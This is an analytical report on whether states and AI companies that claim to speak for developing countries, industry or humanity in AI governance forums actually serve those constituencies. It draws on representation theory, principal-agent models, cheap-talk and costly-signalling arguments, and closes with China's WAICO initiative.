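# Whether AI companies and states that speak for others in AI safety talks serve them

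## The forums, the groups and what it means to speak for others

Since 2023 governments have met in a growing number of forums to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), how to govern it and how to share its benefits. AI companies attend many of these meetings. Speakers there often speak for others. In Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first United Nations (UN) Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the delegation of Uruguay, a country of about 3.5 million people, spoke "on behalf of the Group of 77 and China", the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN, which has more than 130 member states. In the statement, published by the Group of 77 (2026), the delegation called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" for the group and asked for finance, technology transfer and lasting help with skills and institutions.

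It is unclear whether statements made for 130 governments reflect what those governments wanted, what the people of those countries needed, or what suited the few members who had the time to draft them. The same doubt applies to a large state that offers to lead the developing world, and to a company that says it builds AI for humanity.

In this report, a *claimant* is a state or company that says it speaks for others, and its *constituency* is the people, firms or states it says it speaks for. A *representative claim* is a statement, in words or by conduct, that the claimant stands for that constituency and knows its interests. A *mandate* is permission or instructions that the constituency has given and can withdraw. Uruguay had a mandate of a kind, because the group's members accept its chair. Many claimants have none, so a judgement of them has to rest on other evidence, such as what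 they did when their interests differed from their constituency's.

### Where the talks take place

The best-known meetings are the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and moved to Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. The host government runs the event and sets the programme. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, give attendance as 100 at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi, though the last figure is hardly comparable because India opened its summit to the general public. Nobody votes, but governments choose whether to sign the closing declaration, and more than 90 countries signed in New Delhi, including the United States and China. The commitments are voluntary, and Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that the series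 has no secretariat, no governing framework and no system for tracking whether promises are kept from one summit to the next. They also report that civil society groups, which had sessions on the New Delhi programme, could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote, created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies. The Secretary-General proposed them for three-year terms, and the Group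 of 77 welcomed the choice in February 2026. The members therefore speak for no government, and the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives their reason, which is that recommendations would politicise the panel's work of supplying evidence. Those who claim to speak for others still cite the panel to support their positions. Uruguay's delegates, for example, told the Dialogue that the panel's first report confirmed concerns developing countries had raised all along.

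The Global Dialogue is open to all 193 UN members, each with an equal seat, and companies, scholars and civil society groups may also speak. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, a notice from a civil society project on digital policy, reports delegations from 163 countries, so not every member attended. The Group of 77 had asked in April for travel support so that developing countries could take part. The Dialogue's founding purpose, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation and share best practices, so it makes no rules. It ended in a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Speakers in Geneva were therefore competing to have their points included in that summary and heard by the others attending.

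Weapons are discussed in a separate forum. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, a July 2025 draft of the resolution, limited both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI. Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980. The states that have joined the treaty negotiate, while other states, UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups can attend and speak as observers. The parties decide by consensus, which means any one of them can block a decision. A coalition of a hundred states therefore has moral weight but cannot outvote a party that objects.

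In the European Union, by contrast, talks end in binding law. The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the 27 member governments sit, amend it and must both agree. Most laws need a qualified majority in the Council, which is 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the Union's population between them. A large state therefore has much to gain from persuading others that its position is Europe's. Companies have no vote, but they and their associations lobby all three institutions because they have a lot at stake. In 2026, for example, the Union postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Montanaro, in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, notes that the Commission takes in the views of self-appointed groups without requiring them to show credentials for representing anyone.

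### How a group comes to have a voice

The Group of 77 speaks through a chair that rotates between regions each year, and Uruguay holds it in 2026. The members agree on a common text beforehand and the chair reads it out. This gives the chair a real mandate, but the text avoids whatever would divide the members. In July Uruguay asked for capacity, money and respect for national sovereignty, all of which any member could endorse. It covered safety, transparency and human oversight in a short paragraph near the end, adding that countries need concrete support to put such principles into practice.

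Members also speak for themselves. *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) records that Ambassador Jia Guide gave China's own remarks on "Bridging AI Divides" on the Dialogue's first day. Less than two weeks earlier, four members of the group, El Salvador, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama, had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. This doesn't make the common statement false, but it does mean that agreement on a text reveals little about what each member would give up to get what the group asks for.

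South Centre, a Geneva-based research organisation of developing countries, used almost the same words that week. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for "the countries of the Global South". The Global South is a loose name for developing countries and has no agreed list of members, so nobody can check who had consented to being spoken for. The similar wording is not independent confirmation, because the two organisations share members and move in the same diplomatic circle.

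Other speakers choose whom to represent without asking them. At New Delhi, the Indian government championed the "middle powers", states other than the United States and China that hope to shape AI together. These states had not elected India to represent them, but as host it had influence over the agenda, the guest list and the order of speakers. A host can turn that influence into leadership for as long as the guests go along with it.

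*Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published by the African technology industry association AFICTA, presents "business" as a single actor that is investing to widen access to AI. But "business" includes both the few companies that sell advanced AI and the very many that buy it, and the two groups want opposite things on prices and on liability for faults. Companies sometimes take part in talks directly, without an association. France invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a club of rich democracies, in June 2026. A month later, the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, took up the cause of the 2.2 billion people still offline.

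### Representation as a duty and as a claim

Political theorists have argued for decades about what makes someone a representative. Most start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out her distinctions. *Authorisation* concerns how a representative came by the position. *Accountability* concerns whether the represented can punish the representative or demand an explanation. A representative may also *resemble* the represented, by sharing their traits or experience, or serve as a symbol they accept. Finally, a representative may *act* for the represented, in their interest.

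A speaker can represent a group in one of these senses but not another, as Uruguay's case shows. Its delegates had authority to speak, and members who disliked the speech could complain or press the next chair to say something different. Uruguay only partly resembles the group, because the World Bank classes it as a high-income country while many members are among the poorest in the world. Neither the chair's title nor the country's income is enough to establish whether the delegates acted for those members. Pitkin was clear that the formal conditions contain no standard for how well a representative behaves, so a properly chosen speaker can still serve a group badly.

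Pitkin's account also addresses an old dispute over whether a representative should be a *delegate*, who follows the wishes of the represented, or a *trustee*, who follows his or her own judgement of their good. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament who sacrificed judgement to their opinion would betray them. Pitkin takes neither side. She argues that representatives must act in the interest of the represented and may use judgement, but in such a way that the represented do not object to what happens in their name. This matters in AI talks because a company that opposes a rule its users want can easily defend itself as a trustee, by replying that it understands the technology and they do not. That may be true, but the company then owes its users an explanation they could accept.

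Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that Pitkin treats the represented as already existing, with known interests that a representative only has to convey. Saward sees representation as a claim that some people make and others accept or reject. A *maker* presents a *subject* to an *audience* as standing for an *object*, which relates to a *referent*. In Geneva the makers were the diplomats who negotiated the text, and the subject was the group, with Uruguay speaking for it. The object was the developing country as the text portrayed it, short of computing power and keen to build its own AI. The referent was the actual membership, which includes both Singapore and Chad. The audience was everyone else in the hall.

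The gap between object and referent matters because any portrait of a constituency is selective, and a claimant has reason to choose the features that make it look like the natural leader. Saward adds that audiences can "read back" a claim, with a retort such as "who are you to tell me what I want?" British voters did something like this in 2005, when the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed them as deeply worried about immigration and a large part of the electorate did not accept the portrait. A claim can also silence people, because once someone has spoken for them there seems less need to hear them. A lack of protest is then weak evidence that they accept the claim, and a poor country without a delegation at the talks is badly placed to challenge it.

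However, if those who claim to speak for a group also shape what it wants, the group's preferences cannot serve as an independent benchmark for judging them. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (Fossen, 2019) raises this problem and responds by separating acting for someone from portraying someone as something, so that a group can exist before its representative speaks and still be changed by the portrayal. The problem looks manageable for states, because governments have ministries, voting records and written positions, many of them older than any AI summit, against which a later claim can be compared. Humanity has no such record, which makes a claim to speak for it very hard to refute and, for the same reason, weak as evidence.

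### Speakers whom nobody elected

After protesters shut down trade talks in Seattle in 1999, *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?", implying that the charity couldn't speak for others because nobody had elected it. Montanaro's *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* takes the question seriously. Elections leave gaps because a decision in one country can harm people in another who have no vote there. The paper bases the case for unelected speakers on the principle that people whom a decision may affect should have some say in it. The musician Bono had no mandate from Africans when he pressed the leaders of rich countries to cancel debt. If his campaign helped bring more money to fight poverty and disease, it is still an open question whether that result outweighs the missing mandate.

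Montanaro gives no general answer, but offers reasons to trust some speakers more than others. Communities may care less about whether a speaker resembles them than about whether it talks with them and gets results. Speaking for people whom those in power already serve well does little for democracy and may damage it. A speaker's duties also tend to shift towards its donors and investors unless it owes something to the people it claims to speak for. This last warning closely fits frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models, because they need investors' money every year but need humanity's approval only occasionally.

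Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argues that audiences make such speakers representatives. An audience does this when it invites someone to stand in for a group, or relies on that person's word about what the group wants. The group need not have agreed, and even the speaker may be unwilling. On this account, the G7 leaders could have made their lunch guests spokesmen for "the AI industry" by treating them as such. Salkin distinguishes this from authorisation. An invitation gives the speaker influence over the host without giving the group anything.

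Accountability concerns what a constituency can do about a speaker it dislikes. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines it strictly, as the right of some actors to hold others to a standard, judge whether they met it and penalize them if they did not. In the paper's *delegation* model, this right belongs to those who handed over the power, and in its *participation* model, to those whom the power affects. These can be different groups. The World Bank, for example, answers to the governments that fund it, while its critics want it to answer to the poor people whose lives its loans change.

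Participation is hard to apply across borders, although it sounds fairer. Decisions by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, affect everyone who buys petrol, but Grant and Keohane doubt that this entitles every motorist to a seat at its meetings. AI has the same problem on a larger scale. Delegation does not cover states and companies, which hold power that no wider public gave them. Grant and Keohane therefore identify seven mechanisms that already work in world politics. The right-hand column below applies them to claimants in AI talks.

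| Mechanism | Who can punish | Hold over a claimant in AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors within an organisation | A government can recall its ambassador; the other states for which the ambassador spoke cannot |
| Supervisory | States, over bodies they created | Strong over UN agencies, weak over a powerful state |
| Fiscal | Funders | Falls mainly on claimants that depend on aid or grants |
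| Legal | Courts | Slight where promises are voluntary, as at the summits; real under EU law |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Bites on companies with a well-known brand |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | Coalition partners can withhold support |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Reaches every claimant, unevenly |

The people with the strongest claims to accountability lack access to the strongest mechanisms for it. Grant and Keohane conclude that great powers face few outside constraints beyond their peers' displeasure and damage to their reputation, and that they can often ignore both. Shareholders can discipline a company's managers but have little reason to object when the company gains at outsiders' expense. Small, poor countries lack the means to hold powerful actors to account regularly, and their publics have even fewer means.

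### Agents that drift

Even a speaker with a proper mandate can misuse it. Economists and political scientists study this as the principal-agent problem. A principal hands a task to an agent, which has its own aims and usually knows more than the principal about the task and its own effort. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, call the resulting unwanted behaviour *slack*. An agent *shirks* when it does less than it could for the principal, and *slips* when it moves the outcome towards its own preferences.

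When a chair negotiates for a large group in a small room, the chair hears which concessions the other side would have made, but most members do not. If the chair settles early to secure a success for its own diplomats, members see only the final text and cannot easily tell a poor bargain from the best one available. They could send observers or demand reports, but monitoring the chair takes money and staff, and so does finding a replacement. Sensible members will therefore tolerate some departure from their interests, as long as it harms them less than preventing it would. A chair who understands this can depart from their interests by roughly that much, and has more room to do so when a member's delegation is small.

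*When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022) studied sixteen UN institutions and found that such drift occurred when staffing rules favoured the institution and it also had either wide access to third parties or both extensive powers and a vague mandate. These institutions had staff and budgets, so the result may not apply to a chair who serves for a year, although a mandate to represent "the interests of developing countries" is also very vague.

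The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that, instead of supervising an agent closely, a principal can save effort by choosing one who already wants what the principal wants, and then asking for reasons more often than threatening penalties. This helps only a principal who has a choice of agents.

It also assumes that there is a principal. Hawkins and colleagues insist that a principal must be able both to grant authority and to take it back. By that definition, a self-appointed leader of the middle powers, or a company that speaks for humanity, is nobody's agent and has no instructions to break. Those it claims to speak for may lose as much as if an agent had betrayed them, but they have no agent to dismiss.

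### Governments and their peoples

Uruguay answered to the group's governments, which may or may not answer to their own people. Grant and Keohane observe that supervision by states is only as democratic as the states themselves. A chair could do exactly what every member government wanted while millions of people in those countries wanted something else.

The consultations before the Global Dialogue hint at such a gap. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and the ITU reported that governments were the only kind of contributor to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. This does not show that governments misread their citizens, because the submissions came from organisations and individuals who chose to write, and a health ministry short of computers may know its country's needs better than a campaign group does. But it does suggest caution about claims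 of what developing countries want, since the evidence for them usually comes from governments.

Elections narrow the gap but don't close it, and they do nothing for foreigners. Grant and Keohane warn that the pressures that make a democracy attentive to its voters can also turn it against outsiders. They add that rich countries are on the whole more democratic than poor ones, so relying on domestic elections alone could widen the distance between the two. These issues seldom come up at UN meetings, where a delegate with valid credentials from a recognised government speaks for the country, whether or not its people could vote that government out.

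## Evidence that separates serving others from serving oneself

Valid credentials to speak for others don't show what motivates the speaker or whether the people represented benefit. These are separate questions, though critics often take a state's profit from leading a coalition as proof that its followers lost, and admirers often take the followers' gains as proof that the leader meant well. A state may offer cheap AI models to poor countries in order to win customers, and those countries may still be better off with the models. A company may sincerely but wrongly believe that light regulation is best for the public.

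Motive and effect combine in four ways, which the invented cases below illustrate.

| | The constituency gains | The constituency gains nothing, or loses |
|---|---|---|
| **The claimant mainly wants to serve it** | A chair gives up its own priority to win training money for poorer members, and the money arrives | A chair holds out for a better offer on the members' behalf, and the talks collapse |
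| **The claimant mainly wants to advance itself** | An exporter of AI systems pushes a common technical standard to sell more, and small buyers pay less | A company asks for expensive safety licences in the public's name, which keep out rivals and stop no dangerous model |

The standard example of a self-interested party supporting a good cause comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). While reviewing proposed regulations for the American government, he was surprised that some industries feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. He explained this by comparing it to the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their competitors for a day.

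Both groups got their law, but the Baptists wanted it to reduce drinking, and whether it did depended on how many customers went to the bootleggers instead. Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that "Bootleggers want to limit competition, not intake". They would back a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking, so their interest is easier to see in a rule's details than in its purpose. In 1977, for instance, the American Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power station to install costly scrubbers, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal celebrated alongside most environmental groups. Yandle thought that electricity customers, and in some cases people who cared about clean air, had nothing to celebrate.

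In the original story, the Baptists believe what they preach and the bootleggers keep quiet. In AI talks, a party that claims to speak for others often both makes the moral argument and stands to gain from it. Yandle saw this in climate politics, where he found bootleggers in "Baptist costumes". When members of Congress challenged the subsidy for ethanol made from corn, the corn growers' association used Earth Day 1998 to advertise ethanol as a remedy for global warming. The timing is good evidence of the growers' motive, but it doesn't show whether ethanol reduces emissions.

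A recent case in AI is just as mixed. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes executives who had paid for a campaign against regulation, then wanted formal rules after the government put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. They were tired of unpredictable decisions, but published rules might still serve the public better than improvised ones. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, also notes that partnerships between industries and public-interest groups "need not be cynical".

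Even if only the effect counts, motive helps predict what a claimant will do next. A claimant that mainly wants to advance itself will help its constituency as long as their interests coincide, so members who know its motive can roughly predict where the help will stop.

### The five tests

Whether a company or state has a mandate from those it claims to speak for, and whether its positions match their stated wishes, concern its tie to them. How it acts on issues where it and they want different things is the best evidence of its motive. What it delivers and how the gains are distributed show the effect.

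The test of mandate is whether the claimant has one that the constituency can still withdraw. Evidence can come from charters, rules of procedure, minutes of the meeting that chose a chair, written negotiating instructions or an association's membership list, but not from a list of promises. In *Mandates and Democracy*, a study of Latin American elections, Stokes uses "mandate" for the expectations that politicians create in campaigns about what they will do if they win. A claimant at a summit can create such expectations without asking anyone's permission. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (1999), in *Elections and Representation*, describe a "mandate" view of elections in which citizens at least choose among the proposals, a step that most AI talks lack. The test can mislead in both directions, because a real mandate may be decades old and not mention AI, and a speaker without one may serve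 people well.

One test is whether the claimant asks for what the constituency asks for when it speaks for itself, in national AI strategies, consultation submissions, votes and separate statements. Emphasis matters as well as content, because a claimant can list ten requests and press only the one it likes. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, makes the related point that a group that wins on 20% of the issues may have done very well if those were the issues it cared about. He also warns that interviews tend to bring out the positions people take, possibly for tactical reasons, instead of what they want. A poor government may request what it expects a donor to give. A match on very general wishes is weak evidence, since hardly anyone at these meetings opposes building skills.

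Conduct on divergent issues takes more work to assess, because an observer first has to find a question on which the claimant and its constituency want different things, and then see what the claimant did. Successive drafts of a text are the best evidence, especially if they record who proposed each change, because those changes would expose Yandle's bootleggers. Recorded votes, budgets and lobbying records also help. A company that praises a law in public but privately asks officials to exempt its main product shows that it is serving itself. These records have gaps, however, because delegations often settle the hardest wording in private and a decision by consensus leaves no list of votes. Lobbying registers also miss much of the work of deciding which subjects come up at all. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) named this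 channel of industry influence more often than any other, in 15 of 17 interviews. A claimant can also appear to make a sacrifice by giving way on something it never much wanted.

Budgets, payment records, audits and contracts are better evidence of delivery than announcements are. So are records of use, such as how many hours researchers spent on a donated computer. An announced sum may include money from an older pledge. Claimants also have reason to deliver what is easy to count, so thousands of people may receive certificates from a short online course while the promised data centre never opens. Failure to deliver does not always count against the claimant, because a parliament may refuse the money that a minister promised in good faith.

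The last test is to trace who gained, using procurement records, company accounts, trade figures and the exemptions in the final text. Yandle describes how the timber company Weyerhaeuser gained from protection of the northern spotted owl, even though it restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land. Courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the American north-west to logging, which pushed up the price of lumber, and the company's earnings for the first quarter of 1992 rose 81% to $86.6 million. However, a claimant can profit without its constituency losing, and some gains, such as preventing an accident through safety rules, don't appear in any accounts.

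### Why friendly words prove little

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that take no money or effort to make and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, to show when such talk carries information. Her employer wants to give her a demanding job if she is able and an easy one if she is not. If the easy job would bore an able Sally and the demanding one would strain a less able Sally, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor performance, Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will then say she is able in either case, and the employer learns nothing from it.

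Those who claim to serve others in AI talks usually benefit from being believed, whether or not the claim is true. For example, a state that wants to serve developing countries and a state that wants to use them as a voting bloc both benefit if those countries see it as a friend, so both will claim to be one.

Interests often overlap only in part, and vague statements can then be more credible than exact ones. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows this mathematically. Suppose only the speaker knows the true value *t* of something and wants the listener to believe it is *t + b*, where *b* measures how far their interests diverge. Exact figures are then uninformative, because if the listener subtracts a margin for exaggeration, the speaker adds the same margin back. But the speaker can credibly report which of a few broad bands *t* falls into, because claiming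 even the next band up would exaggerate by more than the speaker wants. As *b* grows, the bands become fewer and wider, until the talk carries no information.

Suppose a coalition's chair tells members how hard the other side is bargaining, and wants to exaggerate a little so that the eventual deal looks better. Members can reasonably believe a broad report, such as "they will give some ground" or "they will give none", but should doubt a precise account of the other side's final offer. On subjects where the chair's interests differ sharply from theirs, members most need to check what the chair says, and should put little trust even in a broad report.

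Statements can be useful evidence. Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less than the theory predicts, and that listeners sensibly start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Sometimes there is no obvious self-serving reason. For example, a company has little to gain from falsely telling a regulator that its own model failed a safety test.

### Commitments that cost something

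Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a statement costly. Leaders can tie their hands, by promising something so publicly that voters at home will punish them for backing out, or sink costs, by paying in advance, as a government does when it mobilises troops. In his model nobody bluffs with either method, though real governments sometimes do, which Fearon calls a puzzle. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds costs that the sender pays in instalments after the promise and costs that the sender pays at once but can partly recover. In his experiments, all four kinds made a sender more credible when the costs were high, and recoverable costs did so even when they were low.

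CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these four kinds to AI in 2023. Votes in international bodies and public promises to test models tie hands. Building test facilities sinks costs. Accounting for the use of chips in data centres is a cost in instalments, and investment in interpretable models is a cost the investor may recover. How much a promise ties anyone's hands depends on who is watching. A government faces few consequences for going back on a vote in an international body if its voters never hear of the vote.

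A self-interested claimant will spend money that brings a return, as when a host spends a fortune on a summit and gains prestige, so expense alone proves nothing about motive. Kydd (2000) states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy actors will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. An exporter that gives a poor country free computing time, usable only on its own cloud service, may be trying to gain a future customer. If the exporter instead accepts a binding rule that lets the country move its data and software to a competitor at no charge, it may spend less that year, but it gives up the hold over the customer that a self-interested exporter would most want to keep. Looking for commitments on issues where the claimant's interests diverge from those of the party it speaks for is a way to find concessions of this kind.

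### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much more a commitment can prove than a speech. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to use it on single political cases. One states the rival explanations, asks how probable the evidence would be if each were true, and multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

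odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence from a true representative ÷ probability of the evidence from a self-advancer)

Here, a "true representative" puts its constituency's interests ahead of its own when the two differ, and a "self-advancer" does the reverse. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any actual state or company.

| Evidence | Probability from a true representative | Probability from a self-advancer | Multiplies the odds by |
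|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly speech | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Costly commitment made | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Costly commitment withheld | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

With no reason to favour either explanation, the odds that the claimant is a true representative start at 1 to 1, or 50%. A friendly speech raises them to 1.06 to 1, or 51%. If the claimant then makes a commitment that requires sacrifice, the odds rise to 1.06 × 5, or about 5.3 to 1 (84%). If the claimant could make the commitment but doesn't, the odds fall to 1.06 × 0.56, or about 0.59 to 1 (37%). The drop is smaller than the rise because half of the true representatives in this example also hold back, perhaps because a finance ministry stopped them, so a refusal is grounds for suspicion but far from proof.

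About thirty friendly speeches would move the odds as far as one commitment, but only if each speech were new evidence. Fairfield and Charman insist that the probability of each new item must be judged given everything already counted. Delegations repeat agreed language, so most of the second speech is predictable from the first. The calculation above also assumes that hearing the speech does not change how likely the commitment is under either explanation.

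Fairfield and Charman add that analysts should treat evidence from an interested source as "source S stated X". A ministry's press release about money it has sent abroad shows that the ministry says it sent the money, and a ministry serving itself would publish one too. A bank record from the recipient is different evidence, so it should get a different likelihood ratio.

The result depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If a self-advancer would make the same commitment 30% of the time instead of 10%, speech and commitment together give 64%. With the original figures, an observer who starts out thinking there is only a 20% chance that the claimant is a true representative ends up at 57%. Fairfield and Charman suggest that decisive evidence should change the odds about a thousandfold, far more than the factor of 5 here. They admit that such numbers are partly arbitrary, but think the method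 is useful for locating a disagreement. For example, two people who argue about a state's sincerity can each estimate how often a purely selfish state would have done the same thing.

Two explanations are also too few for most real cases. Fairfield and Charman consider presidents who broke their campaign promises and distinguish five possible motives, ranging from mainly serving the voters to mainly seeking private gain, with mixtures in between. Most of those who claim to speak for others in AI talks probably have mixed motives too, and the evidence may narrow the range without showing exactly where they fall.

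### Objections to the tests

Members of a constituency may disagree. Some developing countries hope to sell AI services and others only to buy them, so no single position can match what "the developing countries" want. The remedy is to apply the tests separately to each issue and each part of the membership, although, as Dür notes of lobbying studies, dividing a decision more finely makes it harder to learn what everyone wanted on each point. A claimant that sides with the same few members every time represents those members, whatever its title. Where members split evenly, the most a claimant can do is report the split honestly.

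Saward argues that representatives help to create the groups they speak for, which raises a harder problem. If a claimant has trained a country's officials and paid for its AI strategy, the strategy will probably agree with the claimant. Documents from before the relationship began are more reliable evidence, as are the views of similar countries that get their advice from others. Neither is conclusive, because an official may have changed her mind for good reasons. It therefore also matters whether she heard from people who disagreed with the claimant, and whether her government could have refused the advice without losing the money.

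Pitkin allowed representatives to use their own judgement, so a claimant that departs from its constituency's wishes has not necessarily betrayed it. *Mandates and Democracy* reports that many people regard broken promises as a normal part of representative government. Stokes found that politicians may break them because an unpopular policy is best for their constituents, and therefore for their own careers. But those politicians faced elections, which gave them a personal reason to choose policies that would turn out well for voters. A self-appointed claimant faces no election, so it matters whether its departures always suit its own interests. If each departure were equally likely to help or hurt the claimant, five in a row would help it about once in 32 times.

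Finally, outcomes have many causes. A coalition may get the wording it wanted because a richer state wanted the same thing, and a claimant that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. Dür compares three ways of measuring influence. Tracing the steps from lobbying to decision tends to understate it, because private meetings leave no record. Comparing the outcome with each party's wishes tends to overstate it, because parties can be lucky. Asking the participants measures reputations for influence, which can conflict. On European trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of campaign groups. Dür recommends combining methods. One scoring exercise on the 1992 climate convention shows how closeness between wishes and outcome can mislead when used alone. It gave the United States much less influence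 than the European Union or Japan, probably because a party with an extreme position scores low under this method even when it has pulled the result a long way towards itself.

*NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) sets a more demanding standard, under which a group has influence when it deliberately passes on information that changes how negotiators behave. Earlier drafts, and similar talks in which the claimant took no part, help show what would have happened without the claimant. The remaining doubt mostly affects the tests of delivery and gains. Because a vote or a proposal to delete a paragraph is the claimant's own act, it is evidence of motive even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

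## China and the developing countries

President Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 by announcing a new intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He called it a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) had described the plan in nearly the same words a month earlier. Judging this claim requires knowing whether developing countries had called for such a body, what China has given them so far, and what it does when its wishes differ from theirs.

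### From an initiative to an organisation

The claim goes back to 2023, when Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration with no members or staff. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a note from SESEC, the office of Europe's standards expert in China, highlights two of the initiative's principles: that states should respect each other's sovereignty over the use of AI, and that the world should develop AI as a public good under the UN, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

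In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution, sponsored by China, on helping countries build the capacity to use AI. The consensus shows only that no government objected strongly enough to force a vote. The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia chair jointly, first met five months later, in December 2024. It therefore seems more likely that the resolution led to the group than that the group proposed the resolution, as Basu (2026) writes in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. By Basu's count the group has eighty members, including some UN bodies.

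Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point action plan. No country had formally announced membership before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, published by Клерк.ру, a Russian site for accountants, puts the later total at 38 and adds that the Russian government's decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November.

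Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, gave Beijing's reasons at a meeting of the Group of Friends in May. He argued that countries of the Global South must be able to take an effective part in governing AI, so that it "does not become a game of the rich countries and the wealthy" (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). In Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern AI, and he described WAICO as a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

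There is some evidence that this complaint about existing bodies is justified. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan for WAICO with fourteen other bodies and texts, including the European Union's AI Act and the African Union's AI strategy. They gave each one a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, and combined five of the scores in an index:

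orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2 to +3. The AI Act scored −2, the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel 0, the African Union's strategy +1.5 and WAICO +2. The study also recorded who may join each organisation. The Global Partnership on AI, for instance, which a group of mostly rich countries launched in 2020, expects its members to share democratic values. WAICO was meant to admit any sovereign state, set no conditions on its values and put development first. Guey and colleagues found that no existing organisation in their sample did all three.

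Their scores for attention to the global divide in AI, on a scale from 0 to 2, are more telling. Six of the eight Western-led or like-minded bodies scored 0 and the other two scored 1, while the African Union's 2024 strategy scored 2. So African governments had already called for action on the divide when China proposed an organisation to address it, and the Western bodies had mostly ignored it. The Group of 77's common position, which requests finance and training, is further evidence that developing countries want such action.

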